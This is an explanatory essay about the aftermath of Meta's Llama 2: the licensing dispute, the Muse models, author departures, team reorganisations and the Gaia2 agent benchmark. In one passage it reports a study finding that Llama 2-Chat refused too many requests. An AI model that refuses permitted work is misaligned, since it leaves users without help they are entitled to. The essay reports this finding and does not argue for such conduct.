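*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* argues for an "open approach" and for releasing the models "openly". Meta's announcement went further and called Llama 2 open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, rejected that description. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it says that an open-source licence may not discriminate against people or groups, or against fields of activity, and that Meta's licence does both.

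One clause discriminates against very large companies. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the calendar month before the release, must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse. Companies that passed the threshold later are unaffected. Robison said the clause seemed to shut out Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat.

The Acceptable Use Policy sets the limits on fields of activity. The Open Source Initiative objected to its bans on work involving controlled substances and critical infrastructure, since some of that work could be highly beneficial. It was also concerned about the rule that users must obey the law, because laws conflict and some are unjust.

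People usually defend such limits by saying they help prevent misuse. Lambert defended them differently, telling Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was far more open than other leading language models of the previous few years. His view is compatible with that of the initiative, which welcomed wider access and did not dispute Meta's wish to restrict competitors, but objected to the term "open source". "Open weights" more accurately describes what Meta released.

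Meta kept the old term. The Open Source Initiative made the same complaint about Llama 3 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. A commenter on its forum later objected that a clause on Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, excluded Europeans.

### From Llama 2 to Muse

Meta's last Llama release was Llama 4, in April 2025. Meta still offers Llama models under its own licences and use policies, according to its developer page. The *Responsible Use Guide* became the Developer Use Guide, and the update for Llama 4 added advice on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

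Meta released the first model of its next family, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without open weights. It returned to open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a computer with a single consumer graphics processor, as Davison reported in *Meta launches open AI model* (2026). Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, which the Open Source Initiative approves, so the complaints about Llama 2's licence do not apply to it. When Meta released the larger Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

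On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, so Meta already had a newer version when it released this one. The licence is again Meta's own, and its commercial terms let "many developers" use the model for free.

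Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This policy is a clear change from July 2023, when Meta presented openness as the safer choice and released the largest Llama 2 model at launch. It is also somewhat at odds with Zuckerberg's recent remark, reported by Kitson, that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret.

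European law gives Meta little reason to open its largest models. The EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, but Kitson notes that the exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk.

The reasons Meta now gives for open weights only partly overlap with those it gave in 2023. In the October announcement, Meta stresses people's freedom to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home, and says open releases help safety work across the field. It does not repeat the argument about emissions. Meta also acknowledges that open weights raise their own safety considerations, and says it therefore gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. It tested the model against its framework for the most severe risks and reports that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation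 report later.

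## Where the authors went after July 2023

The original Llama paper, published in February 2023, had 14 authors, and Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of them had left Meta. The count refers to that paper rather than the Llama 2 paper, as TechRepublic made clear when it repeated the figure. The three still at Meta were Touvron, Martinet and Faisal Azhar, and Azhar is not an author of the Llama 2 paper.

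The two papers share six authors. Touvron and Martinet had stayed, and the other four (Goyal, Rodriguez, Lachaux and Lavril) had left. The other seven people who left were not Llama 2 authors. The count leaves out 62 of the 68 Llama 2 authors, including ten of the 13 people who led the project. Four out of six is a high proportion, but these six are a poor sample of the whole team. They were all credited on a famous model before Llama 2 came out, which probably brought them more offers than most of their colleagues received.

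An earlier count also covered the 14 Llama 1 authors and could be mistaken for a count of Llama 2 authors. In September 2023 The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that more than half of the 14 had already left. Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* (2023) carried the opening of that report, and a reader objected in the comments that LinkedIn showed only four departures, three of them to start Mistral. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and unnamed insiders can be wrong, so the number who had left by that autumn is uncertain.

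### Later posts

Scialom was not on the Llama 1 paper, so Business Insider's count does not cover him. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) lists him as last author and gives his affiliation as Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that Meta created in mid-2025. The table below gives the posts of Scialom and the six people who were authors on both Llama papers. The dates are those of the sources, and some of the moves happened much earlier.

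| Author | Role on Llama 2 | Later post | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Scialom | Science and engineering lead | Meta Superintelligence Labs | February 2026 | Froger and colleagues |
| Hugo Touvron | Science and engineering lead | Meta | May 2025 | TechRepublic |
| Naman Goyal | Science and engineering lead | Thinking Machines Lab | May 2025 | TechRepublic |
| Aurelien Rodriguez | Technical and management lead | Cohere | May 2025 | TechRepublic |
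| Xavier Martinet | Core contributor | Meta | May 2025 | TechRepublic |
| Marie-Anne Lachaux | Core contributor | Mistral, as a founding member | May 2025 | TechRepublic |
| Thibaut Lavril | Core contributor | Had left Meta | May 2025 | Inferred from TechRepublic |

Mistral was already in the news in June 2023, so Lachaux probably left Meta before the Llama 2 paper appeared that July. She had worked at Meta for five years, Goyal for more than six and Rodriguez for nearly three.

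Goyal's entry is the most likely to be out of date, because Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has since lost several senior people. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Devendra Chaplot left for xAI in March, according to The Next Web (2026).

For the five Llama 2 authors who co-wrote the paper on Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, the last firm date is earlier, December 2023.

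### The feud over computing power

The best-known explanation for the departures is the rivalry between the Llama and OPT teams. The Information reported that many of the scientists and engineers who worked on Llama quit because they were bitter about the rivalry, and that public praise for their models came too late to change their minds.

Joelle Pineau, then the head of Meta's FAIR lab, told The Information that leaders from different parts of the business decided roughly every month how to divide computing power. She acknowledged "some tension" between the Llama team and others over those decisions, as McKay reported, and said that attracting and keeping good people probably took up most of her time.

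The feud is most plausible as an explanation for the Mistral departures, which came within months of its peak in early 2023 and from the Paris group that felt unfairly treated. It is a weaker explanation for why Goyal and Rodriguez left. Both went on to work on Llama 2, which brought the two teams together, and Goyal had already been on both sides. Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab only in February 2025, two years after the feud peaked. Touvron and Martinet belonged to the same Llama team and were still at Meta in 2025.

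McKay mentions other pressures at FAIR in the same period: the lab was moving from open-ended research towards products, Meta had begun company-wide layoffs in November 2022, and the new generative AI group was taking researchers away. The last doesn't explain well why people left Meta, since the researchers who joined that group stayed in the company and some of them may have preferred the new work.

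### Offers from other companies

Researchers who have built a successful model can often leave for a better job, whether or not they are unhappy. McKay points out that everyone who wrote "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, has left Google. Google's troubles were different from Meta's, so a feud isn't needed to explain why many authors leave after a famous paper.

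The 11 Llama 1 authors who left had worked at Meta for more than five years on average, according to Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*. Their long service is compatible with both explanations, because someone may leave after five years out of frustration or because a new company offers a founding role.

Mistral could offer such roles, and its founders had worked with the people they recruited. Lample and Lacroix had co-written the Llama 1 paper with Lachaux, which is a plausible reason for her to join them, but this is an inference from their shared work. Neither McKay nor TechRepublic quotes any departing authors about their reasons for leaving, and The Information's sources were anonymous.

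Meta has also used offers to recruit researchers. In 2025 it hired seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the hardware company Sesame for its new division, according to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*. But Goldman (2025) argued in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* that money alone was unlikely to solve Meta's difficulty attracting and keeping researchers.

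### The reorganisations of 2025

In late May 2025 Meta split its AI organisation into smaller teams. One of them, AGI Foundations, took over the Llama models and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice, while FAIR remained separate. Meta hoped the change would speed up product development and give it more flexibility, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). No executives left and Meta cut no jobs as part of the split.

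The split cannot explain the departures of Goyal, Rodriguez, Lachaux and Lavril, because they left before it. Axios was already citing Business Insider's report on lost staff when it broke the news of the split. If the two are linked, the departures may have added to the pressure on Meta to reorganise.

Within weeks, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, joined him in leading the labs. Later in the year, Meta divided the labs into four groups. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* reported that Wang took charge of TBD Lab, the group responsible for Llama.

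Llama 4's disappointing reception in April 2025 was part of the background to the departures. Critics accused Meta of rushing the release and possibly inflating its test results, and the model seemed to be falling behind open rivals such as China's DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025). In June, the magazine also reported that Meta had been losing leading AI researchers for a year.

The Llama 2 paper gives Meta's GenAI group as its authors' affiliation. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that LeCun said Llama 4's results were "fudged a little bit", with the team using different models for different benchmarks. As a result, he said, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and "sidelined the entire GenAI organization". LeCun said that many people had left and others would follow.

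LeCun knew Meta's leadership well, but he is not an ideal witness. He said he had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to found his own company, after a reorganisation that made him report to Wang instead of Meta's chief product officer. According to a profile in Fortune (2025), LeCun had long doubted that large language models could reach human-level reasoning, which put him at odds with Zuckerberg's strategy. His reasons for leaving were therefore partly scientific, and people who had spent years building those models are unlikely to have shared those reasons.

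Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, and some of the people who left late that year did not choose to go. A departure after the cuts is therefore weaker evidence than one in 2023 that the person was dissatisfied or had a better offer.

### What they worked on next

Those who joined Mistral went on to compete with Meta in open models. In the XSTest study, an early Mistral model was too compliant and Llama 2-Chat refused too much, so people from the same Paris office worked on projects with very different safety results. Lachaux was a founding member of Mistral, but that does not establish that she helped tune the model.

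According to an undated biography for the ai-PULSE conference, Thomas Scialom led Meta's large language models team and was an active investor in generative AI companies. The biography also lists his work on Llama 2, Galactica, Code Llama and Toolformer, a method for teaching a language model to use outside tools. In July 2024 he discussed the tuning of Llama 3, and by September 2025 he was working on ways to test agents.

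That month Meta published *ARE* (2025), with Scialom as one of three corresponding authors. The paper describes a platform for building simulated environments in which agents carry out tasks. Gaia2, a set of tests built on the platform, places an agent in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and invented data about its owner. In one task, the agent must message the colleagues the owner is due to meet and ask who will order a cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent must order one itself.

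In Gaia2, time keeps passing while the agent works. In most earlier tests, nothing changed until the agent acted, so being slow was not a disadvantage. Gaia2 has 800 tasks written by people and another 320 made by altering some of them, for instance by making tools fail at random or giving other agents control of the apps.

An automatic checker decides whether the agent has succeeded. For each task, annotators record the changes that a correct solution must make, such as sending a message or moving an appointment. The checker then tests four things:

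- The agent made the right changes. The checker compares fixed details such as identification numbers exactly, while a language model, Llama 3.3, judges free text.
- Any action that depends on another came after it.
- Actions with a deadline happened on time.
- Nothing was missing.

The agent can search and read any amount without penalty. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, the checker matched their labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. Only 53% of the attempts the language model approved were correct, compared with 99% of those the checker approved.

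Developers can also use the checker's verdict as a reward in training. This is a large change from Llama 2-Chat, whose rewards came from models trained on more than a million human comparisons. Froger and colleagues call training on checkable results "a more reliable alternative to preference-based methods" in areas such as reasoning, coding and tool use. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched annotators' preferences only 63.2% of the time, but that figure isn't comparable with the 98%, because people often disagree about which of two answers is more helpful, but not about whether an appointment is at the right time. Developers still need some form of human judgement for questions such as whether a joke is too cruel.

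Gaia2 mainly tests competence. One of its seven categories is somewhat relevant to safety because it measures whether an agent asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous or impossible instead of guessing. None of the seven measures whether an agent refuses harmful requests, which was the main purpose of Llama 2's red teaming. Of the 2025 models the team tested, GPT-5 did best, completing 42% of the tasks, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2, completed 21%. Meta open-sourced the platform, so outside developers can add their own tests, including ones for safety.

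Scialom's move from language models to agents may not be an example of the sidelining that LeCun described. His interest in models that use tools goes back at least to Toolformer, which came out before Llama 2, and agents have become more important to Meta since then. In June 2026, Dawn Song, the company's new head of AI research, called "economically valuable" agents the next frontier (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*).
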